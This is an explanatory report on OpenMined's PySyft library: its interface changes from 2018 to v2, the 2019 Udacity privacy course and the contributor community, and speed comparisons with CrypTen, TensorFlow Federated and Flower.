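# PySyft in practice: who learned it, who used it, and what held it back

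## What PySyft does and how its interface changed between versions

PySyft is an open-source Python library for analysing data that stays on its owner's machines. OpenMined, a non-profit foundation and volunteer community led by Andrew Trask, develops it. A researcher can use it to compute an average, a table or a trained model from records that she is not allowed to download. The installable package is named `syft`, and OpenMined uses "Syft" and "PySyft" more or less interchangeably.

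PySyft lets researchers analyse data without receiving a copy of it. They send their code to where the data is held and get back only a result. Without such a tool, a hospital that wants outsiders to study its records usually has to give them a copy, and then it cannot know who else has one. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) calls this the data copy problem. Its example is DukeMTMC, a public dataset for tracking people across several cameras. The dataset went offline after a controversy over the use of people's faces without permission, but copies stayed on the internet and researchers kept publishing papers that used it.

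Federated learning, one use of this idea, trains one model across several data holders. Each holder trains the current model on its own records and sends the updated parameters to a coordinator, which typically averages them and sends the result back for the next round.

Remote data science can be used for any analysis. The researcher writes a program, and the data owner (the institution that holds the data) reads it, runs it on the private records and releases the result if it looks harmless. Because the researcher cannot see the real data, she needs mock data to write her program. These are invented records with the same structure as the real ones. According to OpenMined's *PySyft FAQs*, the mock values are random, and owners should copy the real data's flaws into them, such as gaps or misspelt categories. A program that runs on the mock data will then probably run on the real data, but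 its results on the mock data are meaningless.

A result can still give someone away. The average salary in a department with one employee is that employee's salary. Differential privacy deals with this by adding calibrated noise to results. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

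Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether a given person was in the data.

Secure multi-party computation protects the inputs during a calculation. Suppose two clinics want the total of their case counts, 7 and 5, but neither wants to reveal its own. The first splits 7 into 52 and −45, the second splits 5 into −31 and 36, and each sends one piece to each of two servers. One server adds 52 and −31 to get 21, and the other adds −45 and 36 to get −9. These results sum to 12, the correct total, and neither server has seen either clinic's count. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a single piece reveals nothing about the count it came from. Multiplication requires extra preparation and messages between the servers, which is one reason training a model this way is slow.

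OpenMined believes an organisation could protect privacy without any of this mathematics by reading every program and every result. In many cases that is "intractably expensive", and the techniques reduce the expense. This view fits the release history fairly well, since PySyft began as a way to add cryptography to a machine-learning library and became a system for sending code to someone who reads it.

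### Tensors and pointers

*A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) describes PySyft's 2018 design. The design builds on PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose basic object is the tensor, an array of numbers. PySyft aimed to popularise privacy techniques by putting them into tools that data scientists used every day, so it kept PyTorch's commands and changed how they ran.

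Each tensor is linked to a chain of objects, and an operation on the tensor passes down the chain. For an ordinary tensor, the chain holds a LocalTensor, which performs the normal PyTorch operation. When a user calls `send(worker)`, the whole chain moves to the other machine. An empty tensor stays behind, attached to a PointerTensor that records which machine has the data and where. Operations on the pointer run on the other machine, and `get()` brings the result back.

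Other links in the chain handled the privacy methods. One converted decimals to integers because SPDZ, the multi-party protocol PySyft used, works only on integers. For differential privacy, the remote worker clipped each gradient (the proposed correction to the model) and added noise before sending it. A "virtual worker" simulated the remote machine on the user's computer, which let users test all this without a network.

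Here is a mean in that style, for a clinic with four blood pressure readings:

```python
import torch
import syft as sy

hook = sy.TorchHook(torch)            # adds send() and get() to tensors
clinic = sy.VirtualWorker(hook, id="clinic")

readings = torch.tensor([118., 124., 141., 133.])
ptr = readings.send(clinic)           # values move, a pointer stays
result = ptr.mean()                   # runs at the clinic
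print(result.get())                   # tensor(129.)
```

A PyTorch user could understand this script immediately, and Udacity's 2019 course taught an early interface of this kind. But nothing in the script lets the clinic refuse access to the readings, so anyone who holds `ptr` can retrieve all four by calling `ptr.get()`. Ryffel and colleagues also acknowledged that their multi-party code had no mechanism to ensure that every participant behaved honestly. In the README for version 0.1.10a2, OpenMined told users not to use the library to protect any data because it was "very insecure".

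The 0.2 series kept this interface and changed a good deal around it. OpenMined's *Releases*, the version notes on GitHub, list the breaking changes, meaning changes that stop code written for an earlier version from working:

- Version 0.2.5 removed two tensor types, disabled automatic differentiation of square roots because of a memory problem, and reworked the interface for multi-party protocols.
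- Version 0.2.6 removed the `TrainConfig` class and a field of the message format.
- Version 0.2.8 dropped Python 3.6 and renamed "static" and "dynamic" federated learning to "model-centric" and "data-centric".

These mostly hit people who used the advanced features. The clinic script would have survived all of them.

Version 0.3.0 dropped it. OpenMined called that version "a complete rewrite", urged existing users to upgrade and offered to help them over Slack. The notes give no reason for the rewrite. They direct newcomers to a set of demos called Duet.

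### Duet, then domains

Duet links a data owner and a data scientist directly. The owner opens a session, the scientist joins it, and their programs connect over WebRTC, the technology that browsers use for video calls. In version 0.5, as Hall and colleagues describe it, the scientist still handles pointers, and each operation on a pointer becomes a call that runs on the owner's machine. The first big difference from 2018 is that the results go into a store that the owner controls, and the scientist has to ask to see them. The owner approves or denies each request by hand or sets a policy that does so automatically.

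Hall and colleagues wanted existing code to run with minimal change, but an operation worked remotely only if someone had mapped it into Syft's internal tree of supported functions, library by library. In the notes for the first 0.5.0 release candidate, OpenMined listed pandas, NumPy arrays, PyTorch Lightning and others, and warned that support for them was still incomplete. Python 3.6 was supported again.

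Duet suits two people with notebooks open, but an institution needs a server that stays up. From version 0.6, OpenMined put its work into PyGrid, the server side of the system. A data owner ran a "domain" server that held the data and controlled access to it, and a "network" server, later called a "gateway", connected researchers to several domains. Setting up these servers took enough work that OpenMined wrote a separate command-line tool, HAGrid. OpenMined's *Remote Data Science Part 2* introduces HAGrid as a way to speed up PyGrid deployment.

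The later entries in OpenMined's *Releases* show how hard it was to stay on one version of PySyft. The Python commands changed little between 0.6 and 0.7, but the network format changed, so a 0.6 client could not work with a 0.7 server. Version 0.7 also replaced the differential privacy engine because, OpenMined said, the old one handled values element by element and the project wanted to reach a billion rows. Version 0.8.0 then rebuilt the server code "from ground up", and OpenMined's stated aims were speed, a better experience for developers and the deployment of custom code.

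The most important part of the interface was how it handled custom code. Version 0.8.0 introduced `sy.syft_function`, a marker that lets a researcher submit an ordinary Python function whole. The data owner can read the function as text and decide whether to allow it. This also reduced the need to map every library function in advance.

OpenMined deprecated version 0.6 when it released 0.7, 0.7 when it released 0.8.0, and 0.8.0 when it released 0.8.1. According to OpenMined's *Releases*, it also deprecated 0.8.2 when it released 0.8.3. Deprecating a version does not necessarily break code written for it, and OpenMined wrote that the public interface had changed little between 0.8 and 0.8.1. But names in the interface kept changing. For example, Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pysyft*, a copy of the change log in an index of open-source projects, lists the renaming of `client.me` to `client.account`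 in 0.8.8. OpenMined's own teaching material also fell behind the releases. The 0.8.0 notes deprecate version 0.7 but tell students of the foundation's third course to use it, and the 0.8.3 notes repeat that advice.

OpenMined responded by adding a command, `sy.requires`, that pins versions to keep notebooks and tutorials compatible with the installed library. In the README for 0.8.1, OpenMined sets the permitted range to `>=0.8.1,<0.8.2`. The next README, which survives in OpenMined's *dhreb/PySyft*, has `>=0.8.2,<0.8.3`. A tutorial pinned this way worked with only one patch release, the smallest step in the numbering, which users of most libraries expect to contain only bug fixes. In the second README, OpenMined also calls it "best" to run matching versions of PySyft and its server. By the 0.9.5 README, which Ecosyste.ms' *pysyft* reproduces, client and server "must use the same" version.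 A researcher who works with two institutions on different releases therefore needs two installations.

In version 0.8.0, OpenMined made HAGrid a dependency of `syft`, so everyone who installed the library also got the tool. The package list on the *Andrew Trask* page of PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, now marks HAGrid as deprecated and links to newer deployment instructions. The 0.9.5 README describes deployment with either a single Docker container or Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

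### The same mean in version 0.9

Version 0.9 renamed the domain a "datasite". OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* compares a datasite to a website that sends visitors answers based on its files instead of the files themselves. OpenMined says there that the release moves beyond the earlier focus on federated learning and that the purpose is control over who uses data and how. An owner can also keep the server where researchers try out code physically separate from the one that runs it on real data.

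The clinic's mean now involves two people with separate logins:

```python
import numpy as np
import syft as sy

# Data owner: start a datasite, upload real and mock readings
site = sy.orchestra.launch(name="clinic", reset=True)
owner = site.login(email="info@openmined.org", password="changethis")
asset = sy.Asset(name="readings",
                 data=np.array([118., 124., 141., 133.]),
                 mock=np.array([100., 110., 120., 130.]))
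owner.upload_dataset(sy.Dataset(name="Pressure", asset_list=[asset]))
owner.users.create(name="Ana", email="ana@uni.edu",
                   password="pw", password_verify="pw")

# Researcher: write a function and ask for permission to run it
ana = site.login(email="ana@uni.edu", password="pw")
readings = ana.datasets[0].assets[0]

@sy.syft_function_single_use(data=readings)
def mean_pressure(data):
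    return data.mean()

ana.code.request_code_execution(mean_pressure)

# Data owner: read the code, then approve
owner.requests[0].approve()

# Researcher: run the approved function
print(ana.code.mean_pressure(data=readings).get())   # 129.0
```

Only the 2018 script's imports and the line that creates the tensor still run here. `sy.TorchHook` and `sy.VirtualWorker` fail because those names no longer exist. `readings.send(clinic)` fails because the hook gave tensors their `send()` method. The last two lines then have no pointer to act on. `get()` still exists, but it now fetches the output of a function that the data owner has approved. Search-and-replace can't convert the old script, because it has no data owner, mock data or request.

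The extra lines give the clinic control it lacked in 2018. Ana sees the mock readings, whose mean is 115, and gets the real mean, 129, only after the clinic approves. But from 0.7.0 to 0.9.1, OpenMined repeated in its notes that Syft was "not yet ready for pilots on private data" without the foundation's help.

### SyftBox, Syft Space and PySyft v2

The 0.9 line ended in 2025. SourceForge (2025) dates the files of 0.9.5, the last stable version, to 13 February 2025. Six betas of 0.9.6 followed, but there was no final release. According to Ecosyste.ms' *pysyft*, the most recent change to the repository as of August 2025 was from 15 July.

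By then OpenMined had been building SyftBox, a program that keeps a folder on the user's computer in sync with a server, for a year. Ecosyste.ms gives 15 August 2024 as the creation date of its repository. According to OpenMined's description of *syft-rds*, the SyftBox add-on for remote data science, the private dataset sits in a directory that never syncs, and the mock dataset sits in a public folder that does, so other users can explore its structure and submit jobs. The data owner no longer has to run a datasite server. Like earlier PySyft releases, version 0.5.0 of *syft-rds* made a breaking change, and it came with its own migration guide. Trask's PyPI page lists eight small packages whose descriptions mention SyftBox, for tasks such as permissions, job queues and key storage.

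Syft Space is a separate product for a different use. A data holder loads documents into it, and a language model answers other people's questions using passages retrieved from those documents. The data holder sets limits on access and query rate. In its change log, OpenMined (2026) dates the first version to December 2025 and version 0.2.8 to March 2026.

The line of development that leads back to PySyft began in another repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *Syft Client* dates to 20 August 2025. OpenMined's *Syft-client* describes a library that carries jobs and results through cloud storage such as Google Drive, so an institution needs no new infrastructure. The library also works when the two sides are not online at the same time. PyPI (2026) lists a release on 2 April 2026.

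OpenMined has since given this library the old name. OpenMined's *PySyft v2* presents `syft` 0.10 and later as the successor of syft-client, and 0.10.2 is the current release. So PySyft is under active development in late 2026, but the code that carried the name until 2025 is not. In the new version the clinic's mean is a script that reads one file and writes another:

```python
# mean_pressure.py
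import json
import syft as sy

path = sy.resolve_dataset_file_path("readings")
values = [float(line) for line in open(path)]
with open("outputs/result.json", "w") as out:
    json.dump(sum(values) / len(values), out)
```

The researcher submits the file with `submit_python_job`, the owner approves and runs the job, and both sides call `sync()` to exchange files through the shared drive. Both need a Google account and, outside Google's hosted notebooks, an access token, which takes about 15 minutes to set up the first time. The datasite, asset upload and decorated function from the 0.9 example are gone.

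OpenMined tells anyone who depends on the older interface to pin `syft<0.10`. The pin matters because the installation command in the 0.9.5 README, `pip install -U syft`, now fetches v2. Plenty of old code is apparently still in use, or at least still being downloaded. In one quarter of 2026, pepy.tech's *syft*, a download counter, showed 0.9.5 as the most downloaded version, with 12.6 per cent of downloads, followed by 0.2.9, the last version before the 0.3 rewrite, with 4.4 per cent. Those counts include automated test systems, so they are a poor measure of how many people use each version. No 0.10 release was among the eight versions listed by name.

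## The 2019 Udacity course and the volunteer community

In 2019 Facebook paid for 5,000 places on Secure and Private AI, a course that taught the early, pointer-based PySyft. The online school Udacity built the course, and Andrew Trask taught it. Udacity (2019) announced it on 1 May at F8, Facebook's annual developer conference, and opened it to everyone for free on 30 May. Facebook's money paid for a supported version with a student community, project feedback and webinars. The 300 best students would then get a full scholarship for a Nanodegree, one of Udacity's longer programmes, in deep learning or computer vision.

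The two companies had already done this on a larger scale. Their PyTorch scholarship, announced in October 2018, drew more than 18,000 applications for 10,000 places and also led to 300 full scholarships. The privacy course had half as many places, so a student's chance of a full scholarship was 6 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the PyTorch programme. More than half of the PyTorch applicants got a place, which suggests that initial admission to these programmes was not very selective. Neither company seems to have published the number of applications for the privacy course.

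Facebook had an obvious public relations reason to pay for privacy lessons. *5 Takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's F8 Keynote* (Abril, 2019) reported that the company expected a fine of up to $5 billion from the US Federal Trade Commission. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had harvested information from up to 87 million Facebook users. Zuckerberg told the conference, "I know we don't have the strongest reputation on privacy right now." *Udacity Lauches Secure and Private AI Scholarship* (Etherington, 2019) called the scholarships "a good publicity move for Facebook". It added that Udacity also needed good news because it had just announced its second round of staff cuts in a year.

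Facebook gave a different reason in *A Sneak Peek of Udacity's New Machine Learning Course* (2019), citing its commitment to AI tools for the community and not mentioning its own record. Udacity described the scholarship as an investment in developers who use tools like PyTorch. PyTorch was Facebook's library and PySyft extended it, so anyone who learned PySyft also practised on Facebook's software. That explains why Facebook would pay for a course at all, since it had paid for a bigger one on ordinary deep learning seven months before. The choice of privacy as the subject probably had more to do with Cambridge Analytica.

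### What students built

Barmpas's *Facebook-Secure-AI-Scholarship*, a scholar's repository of course notebooks, describes a three-month challenge and lists four topics: differential privacy, federated learning, secure federated learning and encrypted deep learning. Class Central, a directory of online courses, outlines the exercises in the syllabus on its *Secure and Private AI* page.

The differential privacy part starts from the mathematical definition. Students then train PyTorch models to learn general facts from a private dataset without learning about the individuals in it. The easiest case is a count, such as the number of a hospital's patients who smoke. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε satisfies the definition with δ = 0. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the published figure is within 6 of the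 true one about 95 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough for a count of 3,000 but useless for a count of 4.

The course introduces PySyft along with federated learning. Students train a model on data held by several organisations and combine the gradients through a "trusted aggregator", a third party that averages them and passes on only the average. The aggregator is needed because a raw gradient can reveal a record. For example, if a model predicts ŷ = wx + b with squared error as the loss, and a data holder has a single patient, the gradient is 2(ŷ − y)x for w and 2(ŷ − y) for b. Unless the prediction was perfect, anyone who receives both can divide the first by the second and get x, the patient's private measurement. Averaging over many holders makes this much harder for outsiders, but the aggregator can still do it, so everyone has to trust it.

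Secure federated learning removes that need for trust. Students first do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and use secret sharing to divide ownership of a number among several people. They then add up model updates the way the two clinics added their case counts, revealing only the total.

Encrypted deep learning protects the model as well as the data. One project on GitHub uses it for credit scoring. The aim is to let a credit provider license its encrypted model to other firms without revealing the model's parameters. The project's author credits Trask's lectures in the scholarship challenge and worked through federated learning before encrypted deep learning.

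### Running the notebooks today

The notebooks did not specify a PySyft version. The setup instructions in *private-ai*, a copy of the course repository on GitHub, list Python 3.6 or later and PyTorch 1.0 as requirements and end with `pip install syft`. That command now installs PySyft v2, so the first line that calls `TorchHook` fails.

People ran into this soon after the 0.3 rewrite. In the PyTorch forum thread *Federated learning and differential privacy with pytorch*, a user reports that the code from an OpenMined blog post stops with the error "module 'syft' has no attribute 'TorchHook'".

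Version 0.2.7 is probably the best choice for anyone who wants to take the course as Trask taught it. In its README, preserved on PyPI's page *A Library for Private, Secure Deep Learning*, OpenMined recommends the installation option `syft[udacity]`, which adds the other libraries the course needs. Version 0.2.7 requires Python 3.6 or 3.7 and uses PyTorch 1.4. Python's developers stopped issuing security fixes for 3.7 in 2023, so this environment is suitable only for exercises. The differential privacy notebooks should stay usable for longer, because the syllabus mentions only PyTorch for that part.

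Udacity still lists *Secure and Private AI* in 2026. The course is free, has seven lessons and no prerequisites, and carries an update date of 1 December 2025. Udacity does not say in the listing which PySyft version the course uses or what was updated. A newcomer could easily take the date to mean that the code is current.

### From student to contributor

There are no public figures on how many of the 5,000 scholars finished the course, and Class Central has no student reviews of it.

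There is some evidence of students' work. Scholars set up a shared GitHub repository for projects by students and study groups, and each project was reviewed before it was added. Ecosyste.ms' *Udactiy Secure and private AI scholarship* indexes another scholar's notebooks, which include a log of the work the student posted each day during a 60-day challenge. These repositories probably overrepresent students who kept going, since people who drop out of a course don't usually publish a repository about it.

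At least one graduate went on to help build PySyft. Ivoline Ngong told OpenMined (2024) that she discovered the project through the course, and that it motivated her to pursue a PhD in privacy-preserving machine learning. She then helped add automatic differential privacy to PySyft by writing versions of NumPy operations that add calibrated noise to their output. By March 2024 she was on the staff of OpenMined's research team. She had also completed the Padawan programme, six weeks of mentoring on the PySyft code. OpenMined names nine graduates from her cohort.

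Other contributors came by other routes. Yemissi Kifouly, a student in Benin, told OpenMined (2019) that she joined its Slack workspace in January 2019, after reading Trask's book *Grokking Deep Learning*. She didn't contribute at first because she felt she had little to offer, but by November she was mentoring new members. Facebook's scholarships had still helped train her, since Udacity profiled her as a graduate of the earlier PyTorch programme. OpenMined (2023) interviewed another contributor, who started with a talk by Trask at MIT, took one of the foundation's courses, went through the Padawan programme and then joined the core engineering team.

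OpenMined chose which people to feature, so these examples don't show how common such careers are. The course may have helped contributors more modestly, by giving them something to work on. Théo Ryffel, lead author on the 2018 PySyft paper, told OpenMined (2019) that the best way to start contributing was to have a project to complete, and gave the Udacity course projects as an example. Someone with a project finds out which features are missing or broken and has a reason to fix them. Ryffel also remembered how hard it had been to join. Some mornings he found that the repository he had been studying the day before was completely empty.

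### Fellowships and OpenMined's own courses

OpenMined announced its first paid grants in the summer of 2019. According to OpenMined's *RAAIS Grant Announcement*, the RAAIS Foundation, a British charity for AI research and education, funded three people at £2,000 a month for three months. They could choose among encrypted machine translation, a platform for federated learning, and encrypted linear regression for genetics.

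The PyTorch team then gave a larger sum, $250,000, for fellowships through the same charity. PyTorch described two main tasks. One group would connect PySyft to CrypTen, a PyTorch-based library for secure multi-party computation, to make encrypted calculations faster. The other would extend federated learning to phones, web browsers and small connected devices. OpenMined (2019) offered the second group £4,000 a month for three months full-time, or £2,000 a month for six months part-time. Applicants for the Android and iOS jobs needed a basic knowledge of federated learning, and OpenMined told those without it to start with the Udacity course.

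These fellowships gave the course's graduates an early chance to become paid developers. OpenMined introduced nine fellows, and none of their profiles mentions the course. George-Cristian Muraru, for example, heard about PySyft from a friend, did the tutorials and took on some easy coding tasks. The profiles are short, so some fellows may have taken the course without mentioning it. OpenMined also strongly preferred people who were already contributing, which left little time for someone who had started learning in June to begin contributing.

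The foundation then began to teach on its own account. In July 2020 it ran a trial bootcamp, for which, OpenMined reported, almost 100 people applied and 15 got in. In November Facebook AI (2020) announced a bigger project, the Private AI Series, with four courses based on PyTorch and PySyft. They were free, and OpenMined's *Announcing the Private AI Series* promised free technical mentors as well:

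- Privacy and Society, due in January 2021, was a non-technical course for business leaders as well as developers.
- In Foundations of Private Computation, students built the main privacy techniques from scratch. OpenMined's *Releasing the Second Course in The Private AI Series* scheduled its first lesson for 16 March 2021 and a final project for the end of April, in which students would analyse data on a remote machine.
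- Federated Learning Across Enterprises was about data held by several institutions. Its topics included how to find data you can't see and how to clean data you can't inspect.
- Federated Learning on Mobile had students propose an app that trains a model across many devices, and build a prototype.

The third course covers cleaning data that you aren't allowed to look at, a practical problem that comes up as soon as a real institution takes part. It is the least like Udacity's 2019 course, which taught cryptographic building blocks and how to train a model with them.

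### Counting the community

Several outsiders recorded the community's size at different times. Yin (2017), in *Why OpenMined is Becoming a Role Model for Open-Source Projects*, counted members a few months after first hearing of the project. The Sloan Foundation (2021) gave a figure when it granted $648,000 for two years of OpenMined's running costs. Saidani (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Federated Machine Learning Libraries*, collected GitHub numbers for a master's thesis. The table also includes OpenMined's own 2020 figure and a later GitHub record from Ecosyste.ms. On GitHub, a star is a bookmark and a fork is a user's own copy of a repository.

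| Date | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 1,259 Slack members; 58 contributors across 19 repositories | Yin |
| Spring 2020 | more than 7,300 community members | OpenMined |
| 2021 | nearly 12,000 community members | Sloan Foundation |
| January 2023 | 8,300 stars; 1,800 forks; more than 250 contributors | Saidani |
| August 2025 | 9,771 stars; 1,999 forks; 539 committers | Ecosyste.ms |

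The community grew roughly ninefold in about four years. The course took place in the middle of that period, but there is no count from just before or just after it, so we can't tell how much of the growth it caused. The contributor figures can't be compared directly over time, because Yin counted people across all of OpenMined's repositories, including designers and writers, while the last two rows cover only PySyft and may use different methods.

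PySyft was far more popular than similar projects. In January 2023, by Saidani's count, it had more than four times as many GitHub stars as TensorFlow Federated, Google's federated learning framework, and almost seven times as many as Flower, an open-source framework that works with many machine-learning libraries. OpenMined's *PySyft Cracks Top 10 List of Most Popular Open-Source AI Libraries* reports that OpenUK ranked PySyft ninth in the UK in 2024, but doesn't explain how OpenUK measured popularity.

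But someone can star a repository without ever installing the software, and few people later remove their stars. In August 2025, when PySyft had more stars than in any earlier count here, an automated check in the Ecosyste.ms record found no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days. The same record lists a change in July, which was presumably on a side branch. Slack membership has the same weakness, because people who lose interest rarely leave.

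The commit history is better evidence, since a commit takes work. The 539 committers made 23,297 commits, and the busiest made only about 11 per cent of them, so PySyft was a group effort. Volunteers also translated the tutorials into languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. None of this shows how many institutions ran PySyft on private data.

### Was a lack of skills the main barrier?

In announcing the course, Trask called the shortage of data scientists who could use privacy tools "the most urgent barrier" to a world that preserves privacy. Without them, he argued, organisations either leave private data unused, a serious loss in fields like health care, or analyse it without proper protection. Training more people should therefore lead to more protected analysis.

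This assumes that PySyft was ready for people to use, which it was not. In the README for 0.2.7, the version with the special option for Udacity students, OpenMined still warned against using the code to protect data. A graduate who went back to a hospital in 2019 with good PySyft skills could not responsibly have used them on patient records. OpenMined's own grant announcement that summer also attributed the "very high barrier to entry" to encrypted training on several organisations' data to computational complexity as well as technical expertise, and courses can help only with the expertise.

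The argument looks stronger for later years. When OpenMined introduced the Padawan graduates, it said partner organisations were increasingly asking for people who knew PySyft. Trask's theory predicts such demand, although OpenMined gave no numbers and had an interest in promoting its graduates. Job advertisements that stayed open for lack of qualified applicants, or institutions that adopted PySyft soon after hiring someone trained in it, would be stronger evidence. It would count against the theory if trained people wanted to use PySyft at work but gave up because computation was slow, installation was difficult or the legal department refused. A survey of the 5,000 scholars a year or two after the course could have measured both, but neither Udacity nor Facebook appears to have published one.

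## Speed tests and comparisons with Flower and TensorFlow Federated

Slow computation was an obstacle for anyone who learned PySyft in 2019, and the first figures on it come from PySyft's developers. In 2018, Ryffel and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict house prices from the Boston Housing dataset, a practice dataset of 506 rows. Ten passes through the data took 0.22 seconds in plain PyTorch and 10.1 seconds in PySyft with simulated workers, or 46 times as long. Training took 14.6 seconds (66 times as long) with workers that communicated over web sockets, and 15.3 seconds (70 times as long) with simulated workers and differential privacy.

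The code behind these timings disappeared in the 0.3 rewrite. They are history, but they explain a good deal of PySyft's reputation.

### Where the time went

Ryffel and colleagues also report that PySyft took about 19.8 milliseconds per batch, the handful of rows the network processes at once. At that rate, 10.1 seconds is about 510 batches, so plain PyTorch must have taken about 0.4 milliseconds for each. PyTorch did the arithmetic in both cases, so the other 19 milliseconds or so were PySyft's own handling.

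PySyft repeated that handling for every operation. It passed each command down a chain of Python objects and converted any command for another worker into a message (serialisation). One training step consists of dozens of operations, so even a third of a millisecond for each adds up. The web sockets added another 9 milliseconds per batch, although the workers were only browser tabs on one computer. Ryffel and colleagues had not yet worked on efficiency, and they pointed out that PySyft was pure Python, whereas most fast Python libraries run their heavy computations in optimised low-level code.

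This kind of overhead depends mostly on the number of operations and much less on their size. If a batch needed half a second of arithmetic, 19 extra milliseconds would slow it by only 4 per cent, so the factor of 46 applies to very small networks. The developers saw the same overhead in a second experiment, on diabetes data, but that dataset was also tiny (768 rows and 8 columns).

Differential privacy added about 50 per cent to the time per batch, which Ryffel and colleagues called very reasonable. But the 15.3 seconds cover the same number of batches, and the private model learned far more slowly, so reaching a usable model took more than 50 per cent longer. Accuracy on the diabetes data also fell, from 70.3 per cent to 67.1 per cent with ε = 4 and to 60.6 per cent with ε = 0.5. About 65 per cent of the people in that dataset do not have diabetes, so always predicting "no" would have been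 more accurate than the most private version. The clipping and the noise cause this loss, and any library that applied them to so few records would have had the same problem.

### Encrypted prediction

None of those runs used secure multi-party computation, which is much slower. *A Systematic Comparison of Encrypted Machine Learning Solutions for Image Classification* (Haralampieva, Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach, 2020) measured how long PySyft and CrypTen take to classify one image when the image's owner and the model's owner hide their inputs from each other. CrypTen is the PyTorch-based library that OpenMined's fellows were supposed to connect to PySyft. Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach also co-wrote the 2018 PySyft paper, so they had no obvious reason to make PySyft look bad.

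| Task and network | Plain PyTorch | CrypTen | PySyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, three fully connected layers | 0.0002 s | 0.043 s, 1.01 MB sent | 0.5 s, 5.71 MB sent |
| Handwritten digits, one convolutional layer | 0.0003 s | 0.035 s, 0.35 MB sent | 0.66 s, 1.28 MB sent |
| Malaria cell images, two convolutional layers | 0.0011 s | 0.25 s, 8.29 MB sent | 8.26 s, 38.56 MB sent |

Encryption did not reduce accuracy on the malaria images, where PyTorch, CrypTen and PySyft all scored 94.85 per cent. But PySyft took about 7,500 times as long as plain PyTorch. CrypTen took about 230 times as long as PyTorch, which is roughly the slowdown that cryptography causes in a decent implementation. PySyft took 33 times as long as CrypTen, and most of that further slowdown probably comes from PySyft's own code.

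The split is rough because the two libraries use different protocols for ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU is hard to compute on secret-shared numbers because no party can see whether a number is negative. PySyft's protocol needs more communication, but PySyft sent less than five times as much data as CrypTen, which can hardly account for a 33-fold difference in time on a single machine. Haralampieva and colleagues blame serialisation and the communication software.

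Their survey of earlier results also suggests that PySyft is slow. PySyft, which implements a protocol called SecureNN, took 0.66 seconds to process a digit image. SecureNN's inventors reported 0.076 seconds on a very similar network. The hardware was different, so the ninefold gap is only a rough guide.

At these rates, classifying the 2,756 malaria images in the test set one at a time would take 3 seconds in PyTorch, 11 or 12 minutes in CrypTen and more than 6 hours in PySyft. Over a real network at 100 megabits per second, transmitting PySyft's messages would add another 3 seconds per image. A library based on homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers, was even slower than PySyft, needing 549 seconds and 57 gigabytes of traffic for one malaria image.

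### PySyft and TFF in a 2020 test

In *Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks for IoT*, Kholod, Yanaki and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary federated training in PySyft 0.2.8, TensorFlow Federated (TFF) 0.17 and three other frameworks: FATE from the Chinese bank WeBank, Paddle Federated Learning from Baidu, and a framework from the Spanish company Sherpa.AI. They used virtual machines with one processor thread and 6.5 GB of memory to imitate weak devices.

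PySyft had mixed results on the three datasets:

- On 30,000 rows of car sensor data (3.5 MB), it was about as accurate as most of the others but took the longest.
- On 1.5 million rows of sensor data from dumper trucks (157 MB), it ran for much longer and then stopped with an out-of-memory error.
- On 5,232 chest X-rays (1.15 GB), it finished, with accuracy about 10 per cent below plain PyTorch and level with Sherpa.AI's framework.

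PySyft failed on the truck data even though it handled the X-rays, a dataset seven times as large, possibly because the truck data has far more batches. With a batch size of 32, one pass through the truck data takes about 47,000 batches, while a pass through the X-rays takes only about 160. If PySyft did not free a little memory after each operation, it would fail on the truck data but not on the X-rays. Kholod and colleagues did not investigate the cause, and concluded only that PySyft's handling of such data was "not fully debugged".

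Kholod and colleagues also concluded that nobody could deploy PySyft in federated mode, on several machines, because that required PyGrid, which had no release version yet. This is somewhat overstated, since Haralampieva and colleagues, writing in the same year, describe PySyft workers that run on different devices over web sockets. Kholod and colleagues' own feature table also contradicts the claim by listing a federated mode for PySyft. They say that support for PyTorch was only planned, although the whole 0.2 series ran on it. I would trust their measurements more than their descriptions of PySyft.

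TFF also worked only as a simulation on one machine. It had the lowest accuracy on both larger datasets and trailed on the small one. Kholod and colleagues attribute this to its simple ways of combining models, a sum or a weighted mean. But the standard algorithm also uses a weighted mean, and Sherpa.AI's equally simple method lost no accuracy. A poor choice of settings seems at least as likely an explanation.

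PySyft had the most contributors, with more than 250 compared with about 60 for TFF. Baidu's framework had 12, but Kholod and colleagues judged it the most ready for industrial use. They thought PySyft was the only one of the five that might suit phones and perhaps other small devices, because OpenMined had projects for Android and iOS.

### Three different designs

Flower, TFF and PySyft can all average blood pressure over several clinics, but they divide the work differently. Suppose one clinic has four readings with a mean of 129 and another has two with a mean of 120. Federated averaging, the standard algorithm, weights each clinic's contribution by its number of records:

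w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) / (n₁ + n₂) = (4 · 129 + 2 · 120) / 6 = 126.

In Flower, each clinic runs a small client program next to its data. The central part of it, in Flower's long-standing client interface, looks like this:

```python
class Clinic(fl.client.NumPyClient):
    def fit(self, parameters, config):
        return [np.array([readings.mean()])], len(readings), {}
```

The server calls `fit` at each clinic, receives an array and a count, and computes the weighted average. To train a model, the clinic puts its usual training loop inside `fit` and returns the model's weights. Flower doesn't depend on how the loop works, so it can be used with almost any machine-learning library.

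In TFF, the researcher describes the whole computation from above and declares which values are at the clients:

```python
@tff.federated_computation(tff.FederatedType(tf.float32, tff.CLIENTS),
                           tff.FederatedType(tf.float32, tff.CLIENTS))
def mean_pressure(means, counts):
    return tff.federated_mean(means, weight=counts)
```

TFF checks the types and turns the function into a form it can run across many clients. This helps people who invent new federated algorithms state them precisely. In a simulation, however, the researcher supplies the clinics' values herself when she calls `mean_pressure([129., 120.], [4., 2.])`, so there is no private data to protect.

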